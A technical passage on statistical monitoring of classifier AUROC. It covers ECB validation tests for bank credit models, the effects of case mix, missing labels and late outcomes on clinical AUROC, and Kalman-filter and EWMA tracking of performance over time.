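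Banks must compute AUROC on rating grades, even if the model produces a continuous score. Grades create ties, which change AUROC. If the six cases from the first section had only two grades, split at a score of 0.5, their AUROC would be 0.63 instead of 0.81. Under the instructions, banks should prepare the data consistently across periods. This matters most when a bank changes its rating scale, because moving from 20 grades to 8 could lower AUROC on its own.

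Grades can also make s far too small when there are very few defaults. Suppose a portfolio of 500 customers has two defaults, both in the same grade. Of the non-defaulters, 60% have a safer rating, 24% are in that grade and 16% have a riskier one, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. These shares are the same for both defaulters, so the first term of s² is zero. The second term alone gives an s of 0.017, an S of 4.7 and a p-value of about one in a million. The Hanley–McNeil standard error for two defaults is 0.21, which gives an S of 0.39 and a p-value of 0.35. The ECB formula cannot be computed for a single default, because one value has no sample variance.

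### Pooling three years

If the latest year has few defaults, the ECB lets the bank pool it with the two years before. The bank then compares the result with three years pooled in the same way from the time of the initial validation. A customer who stays for all three years counts as three cases.

Pooling three years of grades would be a mistake, because the ratings of a whole portfolio can shift at once. Suppose a recession raises every customer's risk score by half a standard deviation in the second of two years, while AUROC within each year stays at 0.80. If the scores are normally distributed, the pooled AUROC is 0.77 when three-quarters of the defaults happened in the first year and 0.82 when three-quarters happened in the second.

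The ECB's method avoids this by replacing each rating with the share of that year's customers who have the same or a worse rating. A customer in the riskiest tenth of one year then ranks the same as a customer in the riskiest tenth of another, and the pooled AUROC in the example is 0.80 whichever year had more defaults.

When defaults are rare, non-defaulters make up almost all customers, so they are spread over these ranks in nearly the same way every year. A defaulter then outranks about the same share of non-defaulters in each year, so the pooled AUROC is close to the average of the three yearly AUROCs, weighted by each year's number of defaults.

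This average is slow to reflect a recent fall. The table assumes 10 defaults a year, an initial AUROC of exactly 0.80 and a sudden fall to 0.72. The last two columns give the chance of a p-value below 0.05.

| Years since the fall | Pooled AUROC | Expected S, pooled | Detection, three years pooled | Detection, latest year only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.773 | 0.53 | 13% | 22% |
| 2 | 0.747 | 1.02 | 27% | 22% |
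| 3 | 0.720 | 1.50 | 44% | 22% |

In the first year after the fall, the pooled test is less likely to detect it than the test on that year alone. The pooled test is more likely to detect it from the second year on, and twice as likely by the third. A bank that ran the one-year test in each of the three years would have a 52% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, compared with 14% if the model had not changed.

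The delay is longer if the older years had more defaults. Suppose a crisis caused 22 defaults two years ago, and each of the two years since had 4. The latest year then has a weight of only 13%, so a fall of 0.08 in that year's AUROC lowers the pooled AUROC by 0.01.

The formula for s also assumes that customers default independently. *Validation of Default Probabilities* warns that bank data usually cover many borrowers but only a few periods, and that even a small correlation between borrowers can reverse the result of a validation. This warning is about default rates, but it applies to AUROC too. If a slump in construction causes five of ten defaults, and the model rates builders too favourably, the test counts one mistake five times. Adding customers from other years helps because economic conditions differ, but adding customers from the same year does not. Pooling years therefore improves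 the estimate more than the fall in s suggests, as long as the model has not changed in the meantime.

The bank can use one year of data or three, and must report which it used. If it calculated both and reported the higher p-value, it would miss more real falls in AUROC. It can avoid this by choosing the period based only on the number of defaults, before it computes either AUROC.

### An initial AUROC treated as exact

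The denominator of S contains only the standard error of the current AUROC. The ECB treats the initial AUROC as a known number, which it calls "deterministic", although it is an estimate, like the baseline in the simulation section.

If both estimates have the same standard error, the difference between them has a standard error of √2·s. For an unchanged model, S then has a standard deviation of 1.41 instead of 1. It exceeds 1.645 with probability 1 − Φ(1.645/1.41), which is 12%, so a nominal 5% test gives more than twice as many false alarms as intended. The rate depends on how many defaults the initial sample had relative to the current one:

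| Defaults in the initial sample | False-alarm rate of the nominal 5% test |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many as now | 6% |
| Three times as many | 8% |
| The same number | 12% |
| Half as many | 17% |

A large portfolio with 200 defaults in each sample has the same 12% false-alarm rate as one with 10, but each false alarm involves a smaller apparent fall because s is smaller.

The 12% is also an average over many models, and the same error in a model's initial AUROC affects every year's test. If the initial AUROC was one standard error too high, the test gives a false alarm in 26% of years, and the chance of at least one false alarm over five years is 78%. If it was one standard error too low, these figures are 0.4% and 2%.

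Luck in the initial estimate also affects whether the test detects a real fall. If the true AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.72 and each sample has 10 defaults, the chance of a p-value below 0.05 is 55% when the initial estimate was one standard error too high and 5% when it was one standard error too low.

For older models, the initial and current samples are likely to be about equal in size. If a model's initial validation took place before the reporting began, the bank may use the year just before the current one as the initial period, and two consecutive years of one portfolio usually have similar numbers of defaults. The wording also seems to let the bank move this substitute period forward every year, which would hide a gradual decline. If AUROC fell by 0.02 a year, from 0.80 to 0.72 over four years, a bank with 200 defaults a year would expect an S of about 1 each year. With the initial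 value fixed at 0.80, S would reach 3.8 by the fourth year.

### Initial values that are too high

The calculation so far assumes that the initial estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but model development makes it more likely to be too high. The Bundesbank (2003), Germany's central bank, warned that a rating system can overfit its development data and so show more discriminatory power there than on independent data from similar customers. The later fall then comes from the inflated first estimate, and the model still ranks new customers as well as it did at the start.

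Choosing between candidate models has a similar effect, even on fresh data. Suppose a bank compares five equally good models and adopts the one with the highest AUROC on the validation sample. If the five estimates were independent, the chosen model's estimated AUROC would be 1.2 standard errors too high on average, and the nominal 5% test would give false alarms in about a third of years. Estimates on the same customers are correlated, and with a correlation of 0.8 the excess falls to about half a standard error and the false-alarm rate to about 21%.

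In its guide to internal models, the ECB (2026) expects banks to assess candidate models on data left out of the fitting, including data from other time periods. As an exception, banks need not hold out other periods if doing so would leave too little training data. Portfolios with few defaults are the most likely to need this exception, and choosing the best of several noisy estimates also inflates AUROC the most in these portfolios.

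### The two-sample correction

The baseline correction from the simulation section, applied to S, gives

$$S_2 = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{initial}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{current}}}{\sqrt{s_{\text{initial}}^2 + s^2}}$$

For the fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.72, with samples of equal size in both periods, S drops from 0.87 to 0.64 with 10 defaults, from 1.50 to 1.11 with 30 and from 3.8 to 2.8 with 200. The p-values rise to 0.26, 0.13 and 0.003, so only the portfolio with 200 defaults still shows a clear fall.

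The formula assumes that the two estimates are independent, which is roughly true even when the samples are consecutive years of the same portfolio. Many non-defaulters appear in both samples, but most of the defaulters are different customers, because the second sample excludes anyone still in default at the start of the second year. The defaulters account for most of the error in the estimates.

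Banks already report the variance of the initial AUROC and the dates and size of its sample, so the ECB could calculate S₂ for every model without asking for more data. The correction does not help when the initial AUROC is too high because of overfitting or selection. Fixing that requires a new initial AUROC, calculated from customers whose data was not used to build or choose the model.

The ECB gives no reason for treating the initial AUROC as exact. It makes the same simplification in another test, which compares how concentrated customers are in a few rating grades now with how concentrated they were at the initial validation. In its instructions, the ECB acknowledges that statistical tests have limits in small samples and says it will take this into account when interpreting the results. In its letter, it stresses that the tests are simple, resemble those banks already use and do not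 replace the banks' own validation.

The simplification is most defensible when the initial AUROC is treated as a target. The ECB approved the model partly because of its early performance, and can reasonably ask whether the model still performs at that level. S is a correct test of that. But a low p-value can then mean either that the ranking has got worse or that the initial figure was too high. Retraining the model makes sense if the ranking has got worse, but may achieve nothing if the initial figure was too high.

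A 12% false-alarm rate is also tolerable for choosing which models to inspect, since a false alarm leads only to some questions and perhaps a review. The uneven treatment of banks is harder to defend, because a bank whose initial estimate was high by chance gets repeated alerts, while one whose estimate was low by chance gets almost none. Outsiders cannot check how often this happens. *Systematic backtesting of probability of default models with regulatory data* (2026), a staff paper of the European Banking Authority (EBA), notes that results of such tests are rarely public.

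### When AUROC rises and losses grow

Long before the ECB introduced its test, Hand (2004), in *Good practice in retail credit scorecard assessment*, objected to using the Gini coefficient, which equals 2 × AUROC − 1, to decide when a lender should replace a scorecard. A lender only learns the outcomes of the customers it accepts, and it cares how many of them default.

In Hand's example, 10% of applicants are bad customers, and the lender accepts everyone with a score above zero. The bad customers' scores then shift to cluster more tightly just below the threshold. Among accepted customers, the default rate rises from 4.7% to 5.3%, but the Gini coefficient almost doubles, from 0.32 to 0.63, which is equivalent to AUROC rising from 0.66 to 0.82. Across all applicants, AUROC falls from 0.76 to 0.73, but the lender cannot see this because it never learns how the rejected applicants would have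 behaved. The ECB's S would be strongly negative, which indicates an improvement.

In a second example, the share of bad applicants also doubles, and the default rate among accepted customers nearly triples to 12.3%, while the Gini coefficient is again 0.64. The ECB's separate calibration test would very probably raise an alarm in this case. For a portfolio of N customers with D defaults, the test, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, uses a beta distribution with parameters D + ½ and N − D + ½. Its p-value is the probability that this distribution assigns to values below the bank's predicted default rate. If a bank predicts a rate of 1% for 500 customers and 10 of them default, the p-value is about 0.02.

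Those 10 defaults are clear evidence that the predicted rate is too low, but with only 10 defaults, a fall of 0.08 in AUROC has a p-value of 0.19. In a small portfolio, a calibration test can therefore detect a problem before a ranking test does. The ranking test is still needed, because a model that assigned every customer the correct average default rate would pass the portfolio-level calibration test with an AUROC of 0.5.

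### Thresholds in the 2026 guide

The June 2026 version of the guide expects banks to analyse discriminatory power every year, for the whole model and, where relevant, for individual risk factors and segments. It does not prescribe S or a minimum AUROC, but banks must set thresholds for this analysis and investigate when a result crosses one. Any statistical test must be methodologically appropriate and "sufficiently conservative". The ECB relies on the EBA's *Supervisory handbook for the validation of internal ratings based systems* (2023) for interpretation.

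Under the guide, tolerance levels should also reflect the metric's uncertainty, which a fixed floor ignores. With the two-sample correction and a 5% false-alarm rate, the tolerated drop for a model with an AUROC of 0.80 is about 0.045 if both samples have 200 defaults among 2,000 customers. With 10 defaults among 500 customers in each, it is about 0.20, so the AUROC could fall to about 0.60 without crossing the threshold.

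A tolerance that wide is statistically correct but nearly useless for supervision. Under the guide, banks should also compare their ratings with representative external data, particularly where defaults are few. A bank with 10 defaults among its 500 companies might, for example, check whether its ranking agrees with a rating agency's. That comparison can use all 500 companies, but the two rankings could agree and both be wrong.

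## When a change in the population mix changes AUROC

A bank with 200 defaults a year can rule out chance as the cause of a fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.72, and a fresh validation sample can rule out an inflated initial value. Even then, the model may rank customers within each type as well as before. AUROC also compares customers of different types, so it depends on the mix of types in the portfolio.

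### Pairs within groups and pairs across groups

Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, divide the cases into groups and sort the positive-negative pairs by the groups they come from. Then

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,\text{AUROC}_{ij}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{p_i\, n_j}{p\, n}$$

where p_i is the number of positives in group i, n_j is the number of negatives in group j, and AUROC_ij is the AUROC calculated on those cases alone. When i and j differ, the pairs cross groups.

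In their example, group 1 has positives scored 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative scored 0.4. Group 2 has a positive scored 0.6 and negatives scored 0.7 and 0.3. Of the nine positive-negative pairs, the scores correctly rank all five that cross groups and both inside group 1, but only one of the two inside group 2. The pooled AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89, although the AUROC within group 2 is only 0.5. If group 2 becomes ten times as large, with ten copies of each case, the pooled AUROC drops to 0.60 without a change in any score.

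A change in population mix can cause a large fall in AUROC even when the ranking inside every group is perfect. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) gives an example in which every group has a positive rate of 50%. Negatives score 4 and positives score 5 in group 1, while negatives score 8 and positives score 9 in group 2. Every positive outranks the negatives in its own group, but positives from group 1 rank below negatives from group 2.

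Let q be each group's share of the cases. A random positive and a random negative come from the same group with probability Σq², and half of the remaining pairs are in the right order, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \sum q^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \sum q^2\right) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum q^2$$

Changing the mix from 90/10 to 50/50 lowers Σq² from 0.82 to 0.5 and AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75. A monitoring chart would show this drop even though the classifier still separates the classes perfectly within each group and the overall positive rate is still 50%. The formula holds for any positive rate that the two groups share.

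The classifier in this example has a fault, because group 2's higher scores do not reflect a higher risk. A hospital could have this problem if one laboratory's machine inflated every score by the same amount. The fault was there from the start, and the mix determines only how many pairs the classifier misranks because of it.

### An audit of real scores

Movahhedrad and colleagues compare two scores at a time on the same cases, not one score over time, but their audit shows how much the population mix can matter for real scores.

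One study compared 35 uncertainty scores, which are meant to separate wrong answers from right ones, on 11,019 answers by the language model Stable LM 2 12B to exam questions, conversational questions, school mathematics and trivia. For each of the 595 pairs of scores, it used half of the answers to pick the better score and the other half to test that choice. In 239 pairs, the chosen score had the higher AUROC within all four tasks, but in 66 of those it had the lower AUROC under some mix of the tasks. For example, a score based on token entropy had an AUROC at least 0.087 higher than one based on Mahalanobis distance in every task, but 0.123 lower under one mix.

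This does not mean that reversals are common in practice, because the audit searched all possible mixes, including unrealistic ones. Many reversals also depended on how the benchmark defined a correct answer. Of the 62 found on the first half, only 13 persisted on the second half under all three definitions. In a second audit, of scores that flag an image classifier's errors, the same score won in all four families of image corruption in 15 of 18 comparisons, and all 15 winners also won under every mix.

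The reversals in the language-model audit happened because the scale of the scores differs between tasks. When the team replaced each score with its approximate rank within its own task, all 66 reversals disappeared.

### Fewer severe cases

Ranking within groups would be a mistake if one group really is at higher risk. Suppose the hospital's large window contains 400 severe patients, 140 of them positive, and 1,600 other patients, 60 of them positive. The scores are normally distributed, the AUROC within each group is 0.70, and severe patients score one standard deviation higher than other patients of the same class. The pooled AUROC is 0.80. Replacing the scores with ranks within each group would lower it to about 0.67.

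Now suppose a new specialist centre takes four-fifths of the severe patients. The hospital has 1,680 patients left, 88 of them positive, so its positive rate falls from 10% to 5.2%.

| Positive from | Negative from | AUROC of these pairs | Share of pairs before | Share of pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Severe | 0.70 | 10% | 1% |
| Severe | Other | 0.89 | 60% | 31% |
| Other | Severe | 0.43 | 4% | 2% |
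| Other | Other | 0.70 | 26% | 66% |

The pooled AUROC falls to 0.75 because the easy comparisons between severe positives and other negatives are now half as common. Over three such months, with 264 positives, the fall is about three standard errors. A correct test would therefore very probably raise an alert, even though the hospital only needs a new baseline.

AUROC does not depend on the positive rate as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. In the example, removing severe patients changes those distributions. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) explains when to expect AUROC to change. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the features, such as a fever. If the disease becomes rarer, it still produces the same features in those who have it, so AUROC stays the same and calibration changes.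 In prognosis, the features, such as age, usually help cause the outcome. If the patients' features change, the risk at each value of the features stays the same, so calibration is stable and AUROC changes.

The same paper simulates a diagnostic model and a prognostic model in a screening programme, a general practice and a hospital. The diagnostic model has an AUROC of 0.76 in all three, at positive rates from 20% to 50%. For the prognostic model, the simulated risks imply an AUROC of 0.70 in screening, 0.65 in general practice and 0.61 in the hospital, though the model ranks patients as well as its features allow in each setting. The average risk is one in three in both the practice and the hospital, and the hospital's AUROC is lower only because its patients' risks are more alike. *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* therefore suggests treating a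 risk model's AUROC as a measure of how widely risks vary in the population.

van Amsterdam also compared original and later AUROCs in 1,170 validation studies of heart-disease models. The relative change in AUROC had a variance about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. Only 16 of the studies concerned diagnostic models, so the ratio is uncertain (the 95% interval runs from 3.4 to 15). The distinction is not clean in practice either. Reviews of diagnostic tests find that sensitivity and specificity do vary with how common the disease is, and many diagnostic models use causes such as age. A hospital that predicts deaths should still expect some movement in AUROC whenever its patients change.

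### AUROC by subgroup

The most direct check is to compute AUROC within each group and compare it with the same group's baseline. In the example, AUROC stays at 0.70 in both groups. Comparing the groups with each other is less useful because their AUROCs normally differ. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.93 for patients under 40 and 0.87 for those aged 85 and over. If that hospital's patients grew older, the pooled AUROC could fall even if the AUROC in every age band stayed the same.

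This check can miss a real fall in a small subgroup. After the severe patients leave, the hospital has 28 severe positives and 52 severe negatives left, which gives a standard error of 0.064 for the AUROC in that group. A fall from 0.70 to 0.60 would be 1.6 standard errors. Testing five groups at the 5% level also gives a 23% chance of at least one false alarm each month.

*ARMD-Predict* (2026), a study of models that predict antibiotic resistance, does not score subgroups with fewer than 30 cases or fewer than five in either class. That rule is too lenient for monitoring, because a subgroup with 5 positives and 25 negatives would pass, and its estimated AUROC would have a standard error of 0.13 if the true AUROC were 0.80.

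A non-significant difference in AUROC between two groups also does not show that their AUROCs are similar. *Prediction of emergence from the minimally conscious state at 6 months* reports, for patients with severe brain damage, an AUROC of 0.794 for traumatic injuries, with 79 positives, and 0.733 for other injuries, with 39. The P value was 0.35, but the published intervals imply a 95% interval for the difference from about −0.07 to 0.19. The paper states that it cannot exclude moderate differences.

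The hospital could also track a fixed-weight average of the two subgroup AUROCs, which the mix cannot affect. With equal weights, its standard error after the change is 0.037, compared with 0.029 for the pooled AUROC. But this average leaves out pairs of a positive and a negative from different subgroups, so it would not change if the classifier stopped giving severe patients higher scores.

### Reweighting to the baseline mix

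Reweighting keeps the cross-group pairs. If the hospital counts each remaining severe patient five times, it restores the old mix and the expected AUROC returns to 0.80. However, the variance increases because 28 severe positives now account for 70% of the positives' total weight. By the usual approximation, a weighted sample is equivalent to (Σw)²/Σw² unweighted cases, where w is a case's weight. Here the 88 positives are equivalent to about 53.

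The hospital can instead reweight the baseline data to match the new mix, which is more precise. Giving each severe patient in the baseline sample a weight of one-fifth lowers the baseline AUROC to 0.75 and reduces the effective number of baseline positives from 200 to about 118. The hospital can calculate the expected AUROC of 0.75 before it knows any new outcomes. It then tests the new AUROC against 0.75 instead of 0.80.

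*Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) develops the general theory for this setting, where outcomes are available from the old population but only features from the new one. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) gives three estimators of AUROC in a new population. One reweights the cases, one uses a model of the outcome, and one combines the two and remains valid if either part is correct.

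With more than a few features, the hospital cannot count patients in each group and has to estimate the weights, for example with a model that distinguishes baseline patients from recent ones. *Semi-supervised Transfer Learning for Evaluation of Model Classification Performance* (2022) warns that reweighting can perform poorly when these estimates are poor. Reweighting also cannot represent a type of patient missing from the sample or correct for a change in something the hospital does not record. Rare types get the most extreme weights, so a subgroup too small to check on its own is a problem for reweighting too.

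### The AUROC that the predicted risks imply

Another approach requires predicted probabilities from the classifier, but no groups or outcomes. *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters* (van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2019) describes model-based concordance, which is the AUROC to expect if the predicted risks are correct. A patient with a predicted risk of 0.3 counts as 0.3 of a positive and 0.7 of a negative.

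Suppose three patients have predicted risks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The probability that the patient at 0.6 is positive and the one at 0.3 is negative, so that the pair is ranked correctly, is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The probability of the reverse, a wrongly ranked pair, is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. Over all three pairs, the probabilities of a correct ranking add up to 1.23 and those of a wrong ranking to 0.23, so the model-based AUROC is 1.23/1.46, or 0.84.

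*Model-Based ROC Curve* (Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau, 2021) extends the idea to the whole ROC curve and shows how this distinguishes a changed case mix from a worse model. The paper uses a model with a single, normally distributed predictor.

| New population | Observed AUROC | Model-based AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Same as at development | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Predictor varies half as much | 0.641 | 0.641 |
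| Predictor has half the effect | 0.641 | 0.740 |
| Both changes | 0.584 | 0.641 |

The second and third rows have the same observed AUROC, but the model is worse only in the third. The model-based AUROC falls when the patients become more alike, but does not change when the link between predictor and outcome weakens.

AUROC can also stay stable when a model gets worse, if the new population is more varied. In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) simulated a population with more varied patients and a weaker predictor. The observed AUROC stayed at 0.92, but the model-based value was 0.96. They also tested a model that predicts death after brain injury on 14 other datasets. In one of them, HIT II, AUROC was 0.69, only 0.02 below its value at development but 0.08 below the model-based value of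 0.77. In another, SLIN, AUROC was 0.68 and the model-based value was 0.69, so case mix explained most of the fall from 0.71 at development.

The comparison assumes that the predicted risks were calibrated at baseline. If they are too extreme, the model-based AUROC is too high, even though the ranking is unaffected. Sadatsafavi and colleagues show this in simulations where the observed AUROC stays at 0.740 while the model-based curve moves. A gap between the two can therefore come from probabilities that need adjusting rather than from a worse ranking. The observed AUROC is also still noisy in a small window.

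For small groups, van Klaveren and colleagues add information from the outcomes. They fit a regression that lets the effect of the model's score vary between hospitals but pulls each hospital's estimate towards the average, then recompute the model-based concordance with the adjusted risks. In simulations of 40 hospitals with 200 patients each, typically about 31 of them positive, the standard deviation of the estimate was 0.023, compared with 0.048 for the ordinary AUROC.

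The method's estimates are more precise, but they are biased in a way that makes monitoring harder. In the simulated hospital with the lowest true AUROC, 0.664, the estimate was 0.051 too high on average, and its typical total error was no smaller than that of the ordinary AUROC. The method therefore works least well for the subgroup whose AUROC has fallen furthest. It also needs roughly ten groups, so it doesn't suit a hospital with only two or three patient types.

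### An alert that removes its own labels

So far, the hospital has known the outcome of every patient in a window. When some outcomes are missing, the labelled cases can have a different case mix from the window as a whole. In *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022) simulated 10,000 cases and a model with a true AUROC of 0.84, then hid labels in several ways.

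| Cases more likely to keep their label | AUROC on labelled cases |
|---|---|
| All equally likely | 0.84 |
| Hard cases, with predicted risks near 50% | 0.68 |
| Easy cases, with extreme predicted risks | 0.91 |
| Negatives, or positives | 0.84 |

Losing half of the positives at random leaves the average AUROC unchanged, but losing easy cases does not.

A successful classifier can cause that loss. Corbin's team trained three models on Stanford hospital records to predict whether a blood test would come back abnormal. They simulated an alert that advises doctors not to order a test when its result is nearly certain. If doctors follow the advice, the hospital only gets results for the tests that were harder to predict. AUROC on those tests was up to 20% below its true value, which could lead a hospital to scrap a model that works.

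Their remedy is to withhold the alert at random in a small share of cases, here 5%. In those cases, doctors order tests as usual, and each result counts 20 times to stand in for the 19 tests that nobody ordered. The weighted AUROC matched the true one at every alert threshold. The hospital chose the 5% itself, so it knows these weights exactly. Otherwise, it would have to estimate how often doctors ignore alerts, which may depend on facts missing from the records.

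The weighted estimate also varied more as the share of withheld alerts shrank. Suppose 200 tests would be positive, half of them trigger an alert, and the hospital withholds 5% of alerts. It then sees 100 ordinary positives and about 5 with a weight of 20, which together give about as much precision as 19 unweighted positives. Withholding 20% of alerts would raise that number to about 67, but more patients would have unnecessary blood tests. The loss of precision is smaller if nearly all the alerted positives rank at the top, because each then outranks about the same share of negatives.

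### Outcomes that have not arrived yet

Recent windows also lose positives because some outcomes have not happened yet. Suppose the hospital predicts death within 30 days of admission and calculates June's AUROC on 1 July. Patients admitted on 28 June have had only three days of follow-up. If deaths are spread evenly over the 30 days, about half of June's positives are still alive, and the records list them as negatives.

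For the large window, this leaves 100 recorded positives, and 100 of the 1,900 recorded negatives will later become positives. If the early and late deaths have similar scores, the formula for mislabelled outcomes gives an AUROC of 0.78 instead of 0.80. The standard error rises from 0.019 to 0.027. The positive rate appears to halve, although the patients are the same.

An early AUROC estimate can also be too high. The sickest patients often die first, and they are usually the easiest for a classifier to rank. If AUROC is 0.90 for early deaths and 0.70 for late ones, the June estimate on 1 July is about 0.89, and it falls to 0.80 as the later deaths are added. A hospital that compares the early estimate with a complete baseline could miss a large real fall.

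Late outcomes could also explain the hospital's small window, which had 10 positives where about 50 were expected. If the other 40 were late and had scores similar to the first 10, an unchanged classifier would have an average AUROC of 0.78. The observed 0.74 is within half a standard error of that.

The safest solution is to wait until every patient in the window has had the full 30 days, which adds a month to the hospital's detection delay. *Risk prediction in patients with heart failure with preserved ejection fraction*, a study with longer follow-up, makes a similar choice. In most datasets, it tests its model at the last full year in which at least 75% of patients were still in follow-up, which was two years in some datasets and eight in another.

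A hospital that cannot wait can compare windows of the same age, for instance June as recorded on 1 July with March as recorded on 1 April. It must store the date each outcome entered the records and check that staff record deaths as promptly as before, since slower recording would lower the count of positives in the newer window only.

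## Credit scorecards monitored with a Kalman filter

Even a window with complete outcomes can be unusual. If a lender tests its scorecard, a formula that adds up points for a customer's characteristics, on customers from a month with an unusually attractive loan offer, the result may reflect the offer more than the scorecard. Bijak (2011), in *Kalman filtering as a performance monitoring technique for a propensity scorecard*, objects that standard reports use only the development sample and the current one, so one atypical month can lead a lender to rebuild a sound model. Bijak credits a 2007 paper on mortgages by Whittaker, Whitehead and Somers with the remedy of using a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing quantity from a series of noisy measurements.

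### Bijak's monthly refits

Bijak's scorecard predicts which bank customers will apply for a new loan within four months, so a positive is a customer who applies. It has 29 parameters, fitted to Polish credit bureau data on 6,309 customers, 1,229 of them positive, as of September 2005. Eleven more monthly samples followed, each with over 6,000 customers and about the same positive rate. For each one, Bijak

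1. refits the scorecard to that month's customers and treats the new parameters as a noisy measurement of the true ones;
2. draws 100 bootstrap samples, refits the scorecard to each, and uses the spread of the results as the covariance of the measurement error;
3. combines the measurement with the previous month's filtered parameters, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain;
4. converts each customer's filtered score into log odds of applying, and counts the customers whose log odds lie outside a 90% interval based on the original scorecard.

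Whittaker's team could take the covariance from the theory of logistic regression, but Bijak used commercial software whose fitting method was undocumented and therefore estimated the covariance with a bootstrap.

The filter assumes that the true parameters follow a random walk, with a small random step each month. Bijak gives the steps a variance of 0.00001 and the original parameters a variance of 10,000, so that the original parameters have almost no influence on the first update. According to Bijak, the filtered scorecard depends more on the current sample than on earlier ones, but with such small steps this is true only at first. If a refitted parameter has a standard error of 0.1 and the filter handles it separately from the others, the newest refit has a weight of almost 1 in the first month, one half in the second and 9% in the eleventh, when the filtered scorecard is nearly a plain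 average of all the refits.

The share of customers outside the interval was 7% in October 2005, peaked at 22% in May 2006 and was 18% in August. Bijak suggests a maximum of about 10%, which the share exceeded in December, in March and in every month from May. Bijak did not check how often an unchanged scorecard would exceed this limit, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The filter does not cover the line that converts scores into log odds, which comes from the current month's sample alone, so an atypical month can still distort the result.

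Bijak concludes that the scorecard still ranked customers well but its predicted odds became less accurate. The AUROC was 0.716 at the start and between 0.67 and 0.70 afterwards, averaging 0.685. The standard deviation of the eleven later values is 0.010, roughly what sampling noise alone would produce with about 1,200 positives a month. The initial drop is too large to be noise, but all of it happened in the first month. The starting value came from the sample used to build the scorecard, so overfitting is a likely cause.

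Bijak applies the Kalman filter to the scorecard's parameters, not its AUROC. The hospital could not use this method because it cannot refit 29 parameters to 10 positives. A filter for AUROC needs only one AUROC estimate and its standard error for each window.

### A filter for one number

The hospital's filter keeps two numbers from month to month: an estimate of the true AUROC, and the variance P of that estimate. It assumes that the true AUROC takes a random step each month with mean zero and variance Q. Before the new reading arrives, the estimate therefore stays the same but becomes less certain:

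$$P^- = P + Q$$

The new window supplies a reading with variance R, the square of the window's standard error. The filter moves the estimate part of the way towards the reading:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + K\,(\text{reading} - \text{old estimate})$$

The errors of the old estimate and the reading are independent, so the variance of the new estimate is (1 − K)²P⁻ + K²R. The value of K that minimises it, called the gain, is

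$$K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}$$

and the new variance is P = (1 − K)P⁻.

Suppose the estimate is 0.80, with P = 0.0004 (a standard error of 0.02) and Q = 0.0001 (a typical step of 0.01 a month). P⁻ is then 0.0005. The next reading is 0.75.

| | Large window | Small window |
|---|---|---|
| R | 0.00037 | 0.0072 |
| Gain K | 0.57 | 0.07 |
| New estimate | 0.771 | 0.797 |
| Standard error of the new estimate | 0.015 | 0.022 |

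This is precision weighting, where the precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance. The old estimate has a precision of 2,000. The reading has a precision of about 2,700 in the large window and 140 in the small one. K is the reading's share of the combined precision of the reading and the old estimate.

A window without positives has no AUROC, so the hospital skips the update and only adds Q to the variance. Lee, Rempala and Schnell (2026) handle missing days the same way in *Kalman Filtering and Smoothing for Improving Precision in Horvitz–Thompson Estimation*. They filtered daily estimates of coronavirus infection among 11,335 students at Ohio State University, which did no routine testing at weekends.

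The hospital must recalculate R for every window. In a simulation in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Capability Tracking* (2026), a similar filter kept its old R after the measurements became noisier, and its 90% intervals then contained the true value only 83% of the time.

### The constant-weight relative

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) is simpler. It gives every reading the same weight λ:

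$$z_t = \lambda\,a_t + (1-\lambda)\,z_{t-1}$$

where a is the reading and z the smoothed value. With λ = 0.2, a reading of 0.75 after a smoothed value of 0.80 gives 0.79 in both windows, so the EWMA trusts 10 positives as much as 200.

If every window has the same R, the gain of the Kalman filter settles at a constant and the filter becomes an EWMA. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (2025) describes the EWMA as a special case of a standard time-series model, ARIMA(0,1,1), which also describes a random walk measured with constant noise. The constant gain satisfies

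$$\frac{K^2}{1-K} = \frac{Q}{R}$$

A weight of 0.2 is therefore best when Q is a twentieth of R. This ratio implies that the true AUROC typically moves by 0.004 a month if windows are large and by 0.019 if they are small. A team that uses 0.2 for both in effect assumes that the AUROC drifts more than four times as fast when fewer patients arrive.

With λ = 0.2 and equal windows, the standard error of the smoothed value is a third of a single reading's, or 0.0064 for large windows. Limits set three standard errors from 0.80 would then be 0.019 above and below it. If a small window follows a long run of large ones, the standard error of the smoothed value jumps to 0.018, and the smoothed value for an unchanged classifier falls below the lower limit 14% of the time, up from 0.1%. The Kalman filter's gain drops from 0.40 to 0.03 for the same small window.

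An EWMA chart can avoid these false alarms if the hospital recalculates its limits each month from

$$\text{Var}(z_t) = \lambda^2 R_t + (1-\lambda)^2\,\text{Var}(z_{t-1})$$

but it still lets the noisy reading into the average. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) includes EWMA charts among its tests for clinical AI. Where the usual formula for the limits is doubtful, *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) recommends setting them by simulation to reach a target false-alarm rate.

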